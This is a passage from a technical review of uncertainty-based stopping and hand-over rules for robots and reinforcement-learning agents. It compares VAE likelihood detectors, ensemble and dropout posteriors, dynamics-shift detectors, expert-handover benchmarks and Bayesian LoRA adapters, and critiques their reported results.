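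VAEs and a third type of model, PixelCNN, showed the same effect, and so did other pairs of datasets. For example, after training on pictures of clothing, Glow assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. The effect is asymmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues also averaged the likelihoods of five separately trained models, a rough substitute for averaging over a posterior, and got nearly identical results. The approximation to the posterior is therefore unlikely to be the main problem.

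Their explanation is that the house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less around them. The total variance is between 11% and 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. A simplified model shows why this matters. Suppose that familiar images have 1,000 independent pixel values, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the model has learned this distribution perfectly. The log-likelihood of an image is then

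$$\log p(x) = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} x_i^2.$$

For a familiar image the sum is about 1,000, so the second term is about $-500$. For unfamiliar images with a variance of 0.8 the term is about $-400$, which makes them more probable. An image in which every value is exactly zero is the most probable of all, although it looks like nothing in the training set. Glow similarly gave its highest likelihoods to images of a single colour, at 0.59 bits per value. A robot would see a nearly uniform image if its lens were covered or if it had stopped a few centimetres from a blank wall.

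In the simplified model, the second term has a standard deviation of only 22 across familiar images, so an alarm that also went off for unusually high likelihoods would catch the images with lower variance. But this works only if the likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar images hardly overlap, and for McAllister's car they overlapped considerably.

Likelihood ratios are another attempted fix. They compare an image's likelihood with its likelihood under a second model, trained on altered copies of the familiar images, so that the effects of general properties such as smoothness cancel out. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested such ratios on images of house numbers at different levels of brightness. One version had an AUROC of 0.995 at a fifth of normal brightness and 0.947 at normal brightness, but only 0.312 at 1.8 times normal brightness,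 much worse than guessing. The paper's own method stayed between 0.81 and 0.97. A robot that drives from a dim corridor into a sunny room encounters a comparable change in brightness.

Even a perfect novelty detector would stop the car for something new but harmless, such as a black ceiling. In McAllister and colleagues' tests in a new building, a rule based only on the VAE's likelihood averted 8.8% of crashes when the car drove itself 80% of the time. Stopping at random a fifth of the time would avert roughly a fifth of the crashes, so the likelihood rule did worse than chance. The rule averted only 6.1% in the training building, so unfamiliar surroundings can't fully explain the poor result. Perhaps the camera shows mostly wall when the car is about to hit one, and generative models assign high probability to such plain images.

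McAllister and colleagues added a likelihood threshold to a better rule, a threshold on the collision time predicted by an ordinary network, but this did not help either. In the training building, the combination and the network alone both averted 96.0% of crashes at 80% autonomy. In the new building, the combination averted 35.5%, compared with 64.9% for the network alone.

### Translating unfamiliar images into familiar ones

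McAllister and colleagues instead use the VAE to test whether the unfamiliar part of an image could affect the prediction. They replace an unfamiliar image with familiar ones that might show the same situation. For a country road, this could be a city street with a similar layout. A single replacement would be dangerous because the best guess may be wrong. In their example, a self-driving car takes a foreign stop sign to mean "go". They therefore sample many replacements and check whether these lead to different predictions.

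For a new image $x^*$, the car proceeds as follows:

1. The encoder turns $x^*$ into a distribution over the latent variables.
2. The car samples $z$ from this distribution, and the decoder turns it into an image $x$. Because the decoder learned only from familiar images, $x$ usually looks like one of them.
3. The car samples a set of weights $\mathbf{w}$ for the collision predictor and predicts the time to collision from $x$ and the planned actions $A$.
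4. After 100 samples, it applies the usual rule and calls for help if $\mu - \beta\sigma < 2$ seconds.

This procedure approximates

$$p(y \mid x^*, A) = \iiint p(y \mid x, A, \mathbf{w})\; p(\mathbf{w} \mid \mathcal{D})\; p(x \mid z)\; p(z \mid x^*)\; d\mathbf{w}\, dz\, dx.$$

The spread now includes uncertainty about what the image shows as well as uncertainty about the weights. Take $\beta = 2$, and suppose that for any one reconstruction the sampled networks differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. Under a black ceiling, the reconstructions might have ceilings of several colours but all lead to a prediction of about 4.5 seconds. The rule gives $4.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 3.5$, and the car drives on. In front of a strange object, half of the reconstructions might show an open corridor, with a collision after 6 seconds, and half a familiar box, with a collision after 3. The mean is still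 4.5, but the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 1.58,$$

so the rule gives about 1.3 and the car calls for help.

McAllister and colleagues first tested this in simulation. They trained the car in three environments and tested it on 30,000 motions in a fourth, which had the same layout but different wall and floor textures. The VAE improved the trade-off between autonomy and crashes for every predictor they tried. It also helped with the unfamiliar traffic cones, at least at the higher levels of autonomy. In one example, the car's uncertainty was low in the familiar scene and rose when a cone came into view.

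They then trained on the recordings from the real car and tested on 29,138 motions in a different building. The table gives the percentage of crashes averted when the car drove itself 50%, 80% or 90% of the time. The plain network does not sample its weights.

| Predictor | 50% | 50%, with VAE | 80% | 80%, with VAE | 90% | 90%, with VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 85.3 | 87.5 | 64.9 | 66.8 | 50.7 | 50.8 |
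| Bayes by Backprop | 83.2 | 89.1 | 69.1 | 70.9 | 56.3 | 56.1 |
| Concrete dropout | 82.0 | 88.9 | 69.4 | 70.9 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 89.6 | 91.4 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 65.2 | 64.0 |

At 80% autonomy, Bayes by Backprop averted about four percentage points more crashes than the plain network, and adding the VAE averted about two points more. Sampling the weights therefore helped somewhat in an unfamiliar building. But at 50% autonomy, the plain network averted 85.3% of crashes and Bayes by Backprop only 83.2%. The VAE, by contrast, helped more at lower autonomy. It added almost six points to Bayes by Backprop at 50%, but slightly lowered the results of all three Bayesian methods at 90%. The table has no error bars, so differences of a point or less may be chance.

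The choice of approximation to the posterior mattered more than the VAE. At every level of autonomy, the bootstrap ensemble without a VAE averted more crashes than Bayes by Backprop with a VAE. If training several collision predictors is feasible, it is probably a better first step than adding a model of the images.

Moving to a new building reduced safety much more than any of these methods restored it. In the training building, at 80% autonomy, Bayes by Backprop averted 92.6% of crashes and the plain network averted 96.0%. In the new building, even the best combination in the table averted only just over three quarters of crashes.

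The tests used recorded motions and counted every call for help as a crash averted, so these percentages measure only how well the stops were timed. A real car with a slow or inattentive supervisor would avoid fewer crashes. The table also compares methods at equal autonomy, but nobody could set that level of autonomy in advance for a new building.

The method's first step, the encoder, may also fail on an unfamiliar image. McAllister and colleagues assume that the same underlying factors, such as the positions of obstacles, generate the images in both buildings, and that one encoder can recover them in both. They expect the encoder to filter out whatever hardly varied in training and the decoder to fill in something familiar instead, as should happen with a black ceiling. But training may not have taught the encoder to preserve a strange obstacle any more than a strange ceiling. If it drops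 the obstacle, every reconstruction will show an open corridor and the predictions will agree. McAllister and colleagues report that the uncertainty estimates were still useful in practice, but they offer no guarantee.

### Detecting surprising transitions

A model of images can't detect that a floor is slippery if it looks normal, so other detectors model transitions, meaning what follows each action. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) defined detecting changed dynamics as a separate problem and built test environments for it. Their detector uses a recurrent network to predict what comes next from earlier observations, and monitors the prediction errors.

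Haider and colleagues proposed a method in 2023, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), that uses an ensemble in a different way from the rules discussed so far. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, describe its score. Each of $M$ networks predicts a distribution over the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the current state and action, and the agent draws $K$ samples $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ from each. The score is the squared error of the best sample:

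$$u_t = \min_{m \le M,\; k \le K} \left\| s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \right\|^2.$$

Suppose all the networks predict that the car will turn about 10 degrees, but on a waxed floor it turns 4. The networks agree, so a score based on their disagreement stays near zero, but PEDM's score is around 36. The minimum prevents false alarms when the outcome is random. For example, if a door may be open or closed, some samples will match whichever happens. The alarm threshold is the highest score on a separate set of familiar transitions. This keeps false alarms rare, but a single odd transition in that set can make the detector much less sensitive.

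Other detectors use data from longer stretches of time. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis et al., 2024) introduced DEXTER, which computes many statistics of each sensor reading over a sliding window. It then applies isolation forests, which flag a data point as unusual if a few random splits separate it from the rest. A 2025 method by Prashant and colleagues uses variational inference again, training a VAE on transitions instead of images and setting the threshold with conformal calibration.

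These detectors are hard to compare fairly because their scores can drift during a normal run. Prediction errors often grow towards the end of an episode, for instance when a lander touches the ground. If researchers introduce a fault a third of the way through and compare scores before and after it, a detector that reacts only to the passage of time can appear to work. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare each score after the fault with the score at the same time step in a run without a fault. On a simulated moon lander, this lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

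*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) extended the comparison to fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. With the older scoring method, eight of the fifteen appeared to detect faults in runs that had none. The table gives the average AUROC in both studies with the corrected method.

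| Detector | What it measures | Moon lander, nine faults | Six environments, four faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Surprise of a transition, smoothed | – | 0.958 |
| PEDM | Smallest error of an ensemble's samples | 0.874 | 0.917 |
| DEXTER | Statistics of each sensor over a window | – | 0.905 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of predictions of the next state | 0.720 | 0.864 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding the current state | 0.705 | 0.861 |

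Disagreement did worse than prediction error in both studies. This counts against stopping on Bayesian uncertainty, but perhaps less than it appears to, because PEDM can use the outcome of an action, while disagreement is available before the agent acts. For example, if a car mistakes a glass door for an open passage, prediction error may not rise until the car hits the door.

ACTI, the new method in the second study, trains one network to predict the next state and another to infer the previous state from the next one. It takes the difference between the two log-likelihoods,

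$$i_t = \log q_{\mathrm{f}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_{\mathrm{r}}(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t),$$

measures how far this is from its normal value at that time step, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. The idea was that transitions that are merely hard to predict would be hard in both directions and cancel out. The experiments did not support it. A version with only the forward network had an AUROC that did not differ significantly, detected faults sooner and did better on a second measure of accuracy. Mittag and colleagues recommend that simpler version.

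Much of ACTI's lead probably comes from the averaging. At a middle level of severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using a single step raised its AUROC by 0.040, about as much as its whole lead over PEDM. Taking the agent's action into account added only 0.010. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, also found that simple methods can compete. Their detector uses only the mean of an episode and its similarity to a summary of the training data. They report that it needs about 600 times less computation than other detectors and is roughly five percentage points more accurate than strong alternatives.

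Even these results are far from what a stopping rule needs. To catch 95% of the steps after a fault, ACTI would also raise an alarm on 12.8% of the steps in normal runs, the lowest rate of the fifteen. The main comparison also covered only four faults. Three altered the recorded sensor readings after the run had finished, so the agent never acted on the false readings, and the fourth was a stuck actuator. Mittag and colleagues left faults that change the physics, such as a slippery floor, out of the main comparison because they could not reliably vary the severity of these faults in every environment. On the moon lander, where they could, at least one detector found an abrupt or gradual change in the physics with high accuracy. Delayed observations were harder to detect, since each one looks normal on its own, and a change that affected only the main engine was harder still.

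Surprise is also no better a sign of danger than novelty is. A slightly slippery floor may make every transition surprising even though the car can still steer. But in CoinRun, moving the coin doesn't change the physics. Every jump still lands where the agent's model predicts, so a detector of this kind would presumably not trigger as the agent runs past the coin.

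## Experiments with controllers and reinforcement-learning agents

McAllister and colleagues tested their car's stopping rules on recorded motions, so a stop never changed what happened next. Other researchers have built an uncertainty score into a running controller or a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Depending on the design, a high score makes the agent halt, brake, steer around something or hand over control. Nearly all of these experiments took place in simulation, where a crash does no damage and researchers can repeat an unfamiliar situation many times.

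### A variational controller that halts and asks for demonstrations

Thakur and colleagues used Bayes by Backprop to train controllers that imitate demonstrations, then changed the bodies the controllers had to move. The simulated robots were a runner and a swimmer, whose body parts varied in length or mass between tasks. The controller is not told what has changed, and a single observation may not reveal it, because a robot with a heavy torso can look exactly like one with a light torso. The network therefore receives the last few states, actions and rewards together. These inputs show when a familiar push has moved the body less than usual, so the posterior over the controller's weights can respond to changed dynamics without a separate model of transitions.

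The robot halts when

$$\bar{\sigma}_t > c\,\Omega,$$

where $\bar{\sigma}_t$ is the disagreement between sampled networks, averaged over the last $m$ steps, and $\Omega$ is the average uncertainty over all tasks on which the controller has trained so far. The designer picks $c$ and $m$. If $\Omega$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 1.5, the robot halts above 0.15. This threshold is a multiple of a typical familiar score, so the false-alarm rate depends on how much familiar scores vary, which conformal calibration would have taken into account.

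After a halt, an expert demonstrates the current task, the controller retrains on all the demonstrations it has collected, and the task starts again with an updated $\Omega$. Because $\Omega$ starts at zero, the controller always halts in its first task. The experts were programs that the researchers had trained separately for each task.

In one test, the researchers put two similar tasks first and a different one after them. A controller that asks in every task spends its first two requests on the similar pair, whereas one with the uncertainty rule should save its second request for the different task. After two requests each, the controller with the uncertainty rule had earned more reward over all the tasks. The researchers then shuffled the tasks and averaged the results over five runs. The controller with the rule earned nearly as much reward as one that asked every time, with fewer requests,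 and much more than one that never asked. A lower $c$ or less smoothing led to more requests but hardly any more reward.

In these tests, the controller often detected when it needed more data. The researchers measured reward, and a halted robot started again, so the results do not show how many falls the halts prevented.

The one experiment on real hardware used a Furuta pendulum, a pole on a rotating arm that a motor has to swing up and balance. Thakur and colleagues trained the controller on demonstrations of one task, then tested it with different weights attached to the pole, five runs for each. Runs with more uncertainty earned less reward. However, the pendulum never halted, and uncertainty and reward were totaled over complete runs. A controller that fails early spends the rest of the run in positions absent from the demonstrations, and its uncertainty may rise only then, too late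 for a stopping rule to prevent the failure.

The researchers also tried a Gaussian process as the controller. It could match the variational network on a simple task, bringing a sliding mass to rest at a chosen point, but it performed worse when the input grew from 6 numbers to 18. It never worked on the simulated robots.

### Steering away from uncertainty

An agent can also use its posterior without ever stopping, by counting uncertainty as a cost when it compares actions. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, applied this to a simulated vehicle that has to get past a moving pedestrian. At every step, the vehicle considers 11 short manoeuvres with different headings. Five recurrent networks, trained on different resamples of the data, predict the probability $p$ that a manoeuvre ends in a collision. Each network makes 20 passes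 with dropout, so there are 100 predictions per manoeuvre. If $T$ is the estimated time to the goal, the vehicle picks the manoeuvre with the lowest value of

$$200\,\mathrm{Var}(p) + 25\,\mathrm{E}(p) + 2\,T.$$

When two manoeuvres take equally long, the vehicle may choose the one with the higher average collision probability because the networks' predictions for it vary less. For example, a manoeuvre with an average collision probability of 10% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points has a penalty of $0.08 + 2.5 = 2.58$, while one with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 15 points has a penalty of $4.5 + 1.25 = 5.75$, so the vehicle takes the first.

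The method extends earlier work by Kahn and colleagues on static obstacles, which multiplied the variance by the vehicle's speed and so favoured driving slowly when uncertainty was high. Lütjens and colleagues left out the speed because slowing down is not always safe, for instance on a motorway. They also found that the penalty could hinder learning, because an agent that avoids uncertain actions from the start never finds out whether they work. They therefore began training with a large reward for uncertainty and gradually turned it into a penalty. With a constant penalty and an obstacle close to the starting point, training got stuck at a policy that crashed in 80% of runs.

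They then introduced four faults in the vehicle's sensors that had not occurred in training. The uncertainty measure, summed over the 11 manoeuvres, averaged 0.36 in familiar conditions. It rose to 0.82 with noise, 1.37 with the pedestrian's velocity hidden, 1.93 with a fifth of the observations missing and 2.41 with the pedestrian's position hidden. For comparison, they trained the same model without the variance penalty. The version with the penalty collided less often under three of the faults. With missing observations, both versions collided about equally often even though the uncertainty had risen more than fivefold, so a large rise in uncertainty did not guarantee a safer choice.

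The pedestrians in training moved aside to avoid the vehicle. The paper opens with the danger of pedestrians who don't, but when Lütjens and colleagues tested such pedestrians, the uncertainty did not rise significantly. They offer two explanations. Cooperative pedestrians also walk in a straight line while they are far away, so the behavior may not have been new to the network. The other explanation is that dropout may underestimate uncertainty.

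### The same task with a different posterior

Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp (2019), in *Fully Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave a similar agent a distribution over the weights of a single recurrent network. Their training method, probabilistic backpropagation, stores a mean $m$ and a variance $v$ for each weight, as Bayes by Backprop does, but it does not maximise the ELBO. Instead it calculates the probability $Z$ that the current distribution over the weights gives to an observed outcome, then updates

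$$m \leftarrow m + v\,\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial m}, \qquad v \leftarrow v - v^2\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial m}\right)^2 - 2\,\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial v}\right].$$

These formulas give the bell curve with the same mean and variance as the updated belief. In the earlier example with one weight and outcomes of 1 and 2, they give a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2 after the first observation. After the second, they give $20/21$ and $1/21$, the exact posterior. In a network, the weights keep independent bell curves, so "fully Bayesian" overstates the case. The practical advantage is that one pass produces both a prediction and its variance. This took 30 milliseconds, while a dropout ensemble like that of Lütjens and colleagues took 120 milliseconds to run 100 passes one after another.

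In training, the agent met a moving obstacle that cooperated in avoiding collisions. For the test, the obstacle started from random positions and headed straight for its own goal. The researchers then added noise or deleted some of the eight most recent observations. The table gives the average variance of the collision predictions:

| Situation | Probabilistic backpropagation | Dropout ensemble |
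|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Uncooperative obstacle | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Uncooperative obstacle and noise | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Uncooperative obstacle, five observations missing | 0.039 | 0.007 |

The agent with probabilistic backpropagation had no collisions in familiar conditions and fewer than the dropout ensemble in all the others. It also kept farther from the obstacle. Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp attribute this to better uncertainty estimates, but other differences could also explain it. The networks differed in type and training time, and the one with probabilistic backpropagation predicted collisions better even in familiar conditions. Both agents multiplied the variance by 200. With five observations missing, this added an average of 7.8 to the cost for the agent with probabilistic backpropagation and 1.4 for the dropout agent, so the dropout agent may have needed a larger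 multiplier rather than a different posterior.

Neither network would have detected uncooperative behaviour reliably. For probabilistic backpropagation, the average variance rose by only 0.001, while individual values in familiar conditions had a standard deviation of about 0.045. Any threshold low enough to detect the uncooperative obstacle would also have triggered often in familiar conditions. The dropout ensemble's average was unchanged to three decimal places, which agrees with what Lütjens and colleagues had seen. An agent with either network would detect a broken sensor much more easily than a pedestrian who does not give way.

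### An ensemble that brakes at intersections

Hoel and colleagues came closest to testing the whole proposal. Their simulated car approaches an intersection at 10 metres per second and has to cross between up to four other vehicles. It can go, give way or follow one of the others. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the far side and a penalty of 1 for a collision, with a small deduction for jerky driving. Ten networks with fixed random priors estimate the value of every action.

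The uncertainty score is the standard deviation of these ten values divided by their mean. The car chooses the action with the highest mean among those with a score below 0.2, and if no action qualifies, it makes an emergency stop at the intersection. The researchers chose 0.2 after observing the car in familiar traffic, where the score of the chosen action averaged about 0.04 and stayed below 0.15 in 99% of cases.

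For a positive mean $\mu$, the condition $\sigma/\mu > 0.2$ is the same as

$$\mu - 5\sigma < 0.$$

McAllister's car uses this form of rule, with a $\beta$ of 5. The rule depends on an action's mean value as well as on how much the networks disagree. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the car accepts an action with a mean of 0.9 but rejects one with a mean of 0.4. Some of the stops may therefore be due to a low mean and would also have occurred with a threshold on the mean. As written, the rule also accepts any action with a negative mean, however much the networks disagree, because the ratio is then negative.

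Without the rule, the trained car still had occasional collisions in familiar traffic. In one, it braked too late, and its uncertainty had already risen clearly while it was making the wrong choices. With the rule, it had no collisions in 100 test episodes, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. Hoel and colleagues attribute the successful warnings to the rarity of the situations. States that seldom occur in training seldom update the networks, so the trainable parts don't learn to cancel the random priors, and the ensemble's estimates continue to differ.

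For the unfamiliar tests, the researchers raised the speed of the other vehicles from the 8 to 12 metres per second used in training to fixed speeds of up to 20. The car made more emergency stops as the speed increased, and the rule prevented most of the collisions. In one example, both the ensemble's average and an ordinary network predicted that the car would get across ahead of a vehicle approaching at 20 metres per second. The ensemble's score passed the threshold for every action just as the car reached the region where it had to brake, and the car stopped in time. This example directly shows that the alarm came early enough, which a test that only ranks familiar and unfamiliar inputs cannot show.

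Some of the improvement comes from the emergency stop's stronger braking. Ordinary actions limit braking to 5 m/s² and build it up gradually for comfort, while the emergency stop allows 10 m/s² at once. From 10 metres per second, a full stop takes almost 15 metres under the ordinary limits and 5 metres under the emergency ones. The baseline car has neither the uncertainty rule nor the stronger braking, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Testing a car that braked just as hard at random moments, or whenever the expected value was low, would have shown how much the disagreement contributed.

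### Warnings before a fall in CoinRun

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, separated disagreement from expected value. They trained agents on a small number of game levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The new levels are not strictly out of distribution, and their dangers are familiar.

Their simpler game is a grid of 25 squares with one goal and one square of lava. Even an agent trained on 1,000 grids sometimes walked into the lava on new ones. Averaging the values from nine networks reduced these accidents. A separate network that learned to recognise fatal moves and blocked them also reduced them. It ended the game if it rejected every move. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent with this blocker reached the goal less often than the ordinary agent, probably because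 of false alarms.

CoinRun was harder. The researchers removed every obstacle except lava and trained five agents on the same set of levels. Combining their decisions hardly reduced the number of falls, and versions with dropout did worse than the ordinary agent. They then asked whether the five agents' estimates of the current value could at least predict a fall. The score was

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma,$$

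where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five values. Setting $\beta$ to zero shows how well the mean predicts falls by itself.

Over 1,000 new levels, including the standard deviation clearly improved predictions one step ahead for agents trained on 10 levels. The improvement was smaller for predictions ten steps ahead and for agents trained on 25 levels. Perhaps training on more levels improves the value estimates, so the standard deviation adds less. The result suggests that a posterior is most useful when training data are scarce, which agrees with what Raina and Schmah found for digit classifiers.

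A warning one step before a fall is nearly useless to the CoinRun agent, because the fatal decision is the jump several steps earlier. Kenton and colleagues point out that the agent can't avoid the lava once it is in the air. They imagined a human intervening after the warning, a set-up that Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal had used for self-driving. Nobody intervened in the experiment, and a person who could only press the agent's buttons would also be too late.

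### Handing control to an expert

The largest comparison is *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), from a group that includes Plaut. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), has an agent and an expert share control of the same body. A rule decides who acts at every step, so the agent can also take control back. The 19 environments are three grid worlds, 11 video games (including CoinRun) and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agent trains on an easy version, then faces larger grids, harder levels or objects with unfamiliar shapes and colours, alongside an expert it has never worked with.

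Each step under the expert's control incurs a penalty equal to a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step. At $\alpha = 0$ there is no penalty, and at $\alpha = 1$ leaving every step to the expert yields a net reward of about zero. The benchmark averages results over this whole range. It also includes agents that always ask or never ask for help, and such a constant rule can still do well. For example, never asking incurs no penalty, so it is hard to beat where the agent is nearly as good as the expert.

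The rules need a threshold, and Danesh and colleagues wanted to choose one without looking at the unfamiliar environments. They trained a weakened copy of the agent, for instance with 10 demonstrations instead of 100, and let it act in the training environment with the full agent as its expert. Its mistakes there show which thresholds lead to useful requests. The method relies on mistakes from too little training resembling mistakes in unfamiliar environments. It worked well in most of the 19 environments, where choosing the threshold on the real test conditions would have improved results little. But the researchers had left out environments in which the weakened copy was a poor stand-in, and they had to know how well the agent did in the test conditions to recognise these.

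None of the 23 methods came first in more than three environments. Handing over to the expert at random, with a probability tuned in the same way, was often competitive with much more elaborate rules. This may be partly because the benchmark measures average reward. In many games, an expert who acts half the time can repair most of the agent's mistakes, whichever half it is. Random handover would do much worse if a single wrong step caused irreversible damage.

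None of the methods the paper describes uses a weight posterior, dropout or an ensemble, so the benchmark doesn't show whether disagreement between sampled networks would have beaten random handover. It does provide a baseline that the other studies lack. Five of the scores come from the outputs of a single network, such as its highest probability or its entropy. Another method, Deep SVDD, learns a small sphere around the features of familiar inputs, and the agent hands over control when an input falls outside it. The scores from a single network did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

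The study by Danesh and colleagues also gives a reason to doubt that a better uncertainty score would be enough. To estimate an upper limit on performance, they trained a network to decide whether the agent or the expert should act, with access to the expert and the test environment. This network did substantially better than the best practical method in 10 of the 19 environments. On a task in which a robot arm packs pairs of objects into boxes, even the worst version of the network scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best threshold rule. Danesh and colleagues conclude that the practical rules were too simple. A threshold on posterior disagreement is just as simple, since it also reduces the situation to one number. In 15 of the environments, the network did better when it was given the raw observations than when it was given only the agent's internal features and outputs. An agent that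 has learned only to act alone may not represent its own limits in a form that is easy to extract.

### When dropout decides whether to consult a language model

The expert can also be a language model, as it is for the frozen-lake agent of Monteiro and colleagues. At every step, the agent makes 100 passes with dropout. When the total entropy is above the threshold, it describes its position, the surrounding squares and its planned move to the language model, then follows the model's answer. The researchers tested seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

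On new lakes the same size as the training lakes, the language models did not help. On the largest, with 64 squares, the agent reached the goal in 79% of episodes both alone and with the 72-billion-parameter model. It consulted that model in 29% of its steps, but the model almost never changed the move. The 3-billion-parameter model changed moves more often and reduced the success rate to 71%. The agent still failed on about a fifth of the lakes, so either its uncertainty did not flag the steps that mattered or the model could not answer its requests usefully.

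The results were very different when an agent trained on the 8×8 lake had to cross smaller ones:

| Lake | Agent alone | With 14 billion | With 32 billion | With 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0% | 7% | 95% | 95% |
| 5×5 | 1% | 1% | 87% | 86% |
| 6×6 | 0% | 1% | 69% | 75% |
| 7×7 | 0% | 0% | 58% | 68% |

Monteiro and colleagues describe this as a synergy between the agent and the language model, in which uncertainty determines when the agent asks for advice. On the smaller lakes, however, the agent consulted the language model at every step, whichever model it used, so a rule of always asking would have done the same. The success therefore came from the larger language models, and the failures of the smaller ones show how much the outcome depends on the fallback.

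Asking at every step was arguably correct on the smaller lakes, since the agent was lost everywhere, but it would be better evidence for the dropout score if the threshold had stayed the same. The researchers chose thresholds by the results they gave, searching a range that started at 0.1 nats. With four possible moves, the entropy can reach 1.39 nats, so a threshold near the bottom of the range would make even a fairly confident agent ask constantly.

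### Comparing the designs

The studies differ in almost every part of the design:

| Study | Agent | Source of uncertainty | What a high score does | Unfamiliar part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | Simulated robots; real pendulum | Bayes by Backprop | Halts and requests demonstrations (simulation only) | Body length and mass | Nearly full reward with fewer requests |
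| Lütjens and colleagues | Vehicle near a pedestrian | Five networks with dropout | Makes an action less attractive | Sensor faults | Fewer collisions under three of four faults |
| Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp | Vehicle near an obstacle | Probabilistic backpropagation | Makes an action less attractive | Behaviour, noise, missing data | Fewer collisions than a dropout ensemble |
| Hoel and colleagues | Car at an intersection | Ten networks with random priors | Triggers an emergency stop | Faster traffic | Most collisions prevented |
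| Kenton and colleagues | CoinRun player | Five separately trained agents | Predicts a fall; no intervention | New levels | Helps one step ahead, less at ten |
| Danesh and colleagues | Agents in 19 environments | Single-network scores, Deep SVDD | Hands over to an expert | Harder levels, new objects | Random handover often competitive |
| Monteiro and colleagues | Player on a frozen lake | Dropout | Consults a language model | New and smaller lakes | No gain, or a gain with constant requests |

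The table can't be used to rank the approximations to the posterior because the studies differ in so many ways at once. An ensemble with random priors reduced collisions most clearly, but that car also had the strongest fallback. In the table, Bayes by Backprop appears only in a study that did not count accidents. McAllister and colleagues still provide the fairest comparison of approximations under a single stopping rule. They found that a bootstrap ensemble averted more crashes than Bayes by Backprop, though only on recordings.

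Comparisons within a study are more informative, and two studies found similar differences between kinds of change. In the pedestrian and obstacle experiments, missing or corrupted sensor readings raised the uncertainty several times over, while uncooperative behaviour barely affected it. Faster traffic did raise the score at the intersection, but the network there received the other vehicles' speeds directly as inputs, and those speeds were outside its training range. Uncooperative pedestrians pose the same difficulty as the moved coin, because their positions and speeds can each look normal while only their reaction to the vehicle is different.

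Only two of the studies isolate the effect of using uncertainty. Lütjens and colleagues removed the variance penalty from an otherwise identical agent, and Kenton and colleagues compared predictions with and without the standard deviation. Both found a benefit that depended on the conditions, but neither study's agent stopped. The studies of agents that did halt or brake lack a control agent that uses the same fallback and stops the same number of times, either at random or based on the expected outcome alone. If that control agent crashed just as rarely, the posterior would have added computation without improving safety.

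## Stopping in robot foundation models and language-model agents

The driving agent at the intersection could compare ten networks four times a second because its networks were small. Language models and robot foundation models (large networks that learn many tasks from images and text before they control a robot) can have billions of weights. Developers normally keep a single setting of these weights and rarely keep a posterior over all of them. For 8 billion weights, recording how every pair varies together would take about $3 \times 10^{19}$ numbers. A mean-field posterior would need only 16 billion, but developers would have to learn it during the original training. Each posterior sample would also need a pass through the whole model at every decision.

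With only one setting of the weights, there are no other predictions to compare. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the usual formula then gives a mutual information of zero. The formula therefore attributes all the uncertainty to randomness in the outcome, even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. So engineers use substitutes that either keep a posterior over a small part of the model or use no posterior over the weights.

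### Posteriors over adapters and last layers

Engineers often fine-tune a large model by training only an adapter. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind, a layer's weight matrix becomes

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $W_0$ stays fixed. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank $r$ of 8, $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns, so together they contain only 65,536.

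BLoB, a method from 2024, applies Bayes by Backprop to $A$ and keeps single values for $B$. It needs about 1.5 times as many numbers as an ordinary adapter, according to *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025). *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced ScalaBL, which keeps single values for both matrices and puts a distribution only on $r$ numbers between them. ScalaBL adds $2r$ numbers per layer, compared with $rd$ for BLoB, where $d$ is the width of the layer's input. For a rank of 8 and a width of 3,584, ScalaBL adds 16 numbers and BLoB adds 28,672. But the models sampled with ScalaBL can differ only in how strongly they apply eight fixed changes to each layer.

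A third method, training-free Bayesianization (TFB), adds noise to the weights of a trained adapter. It searches for the largest noise level that keeps performance on familiar data within a tolerance the designer sets. The overall spread of the weights therefore depends on that tolerance as well as on how much uncertainty the data leave.

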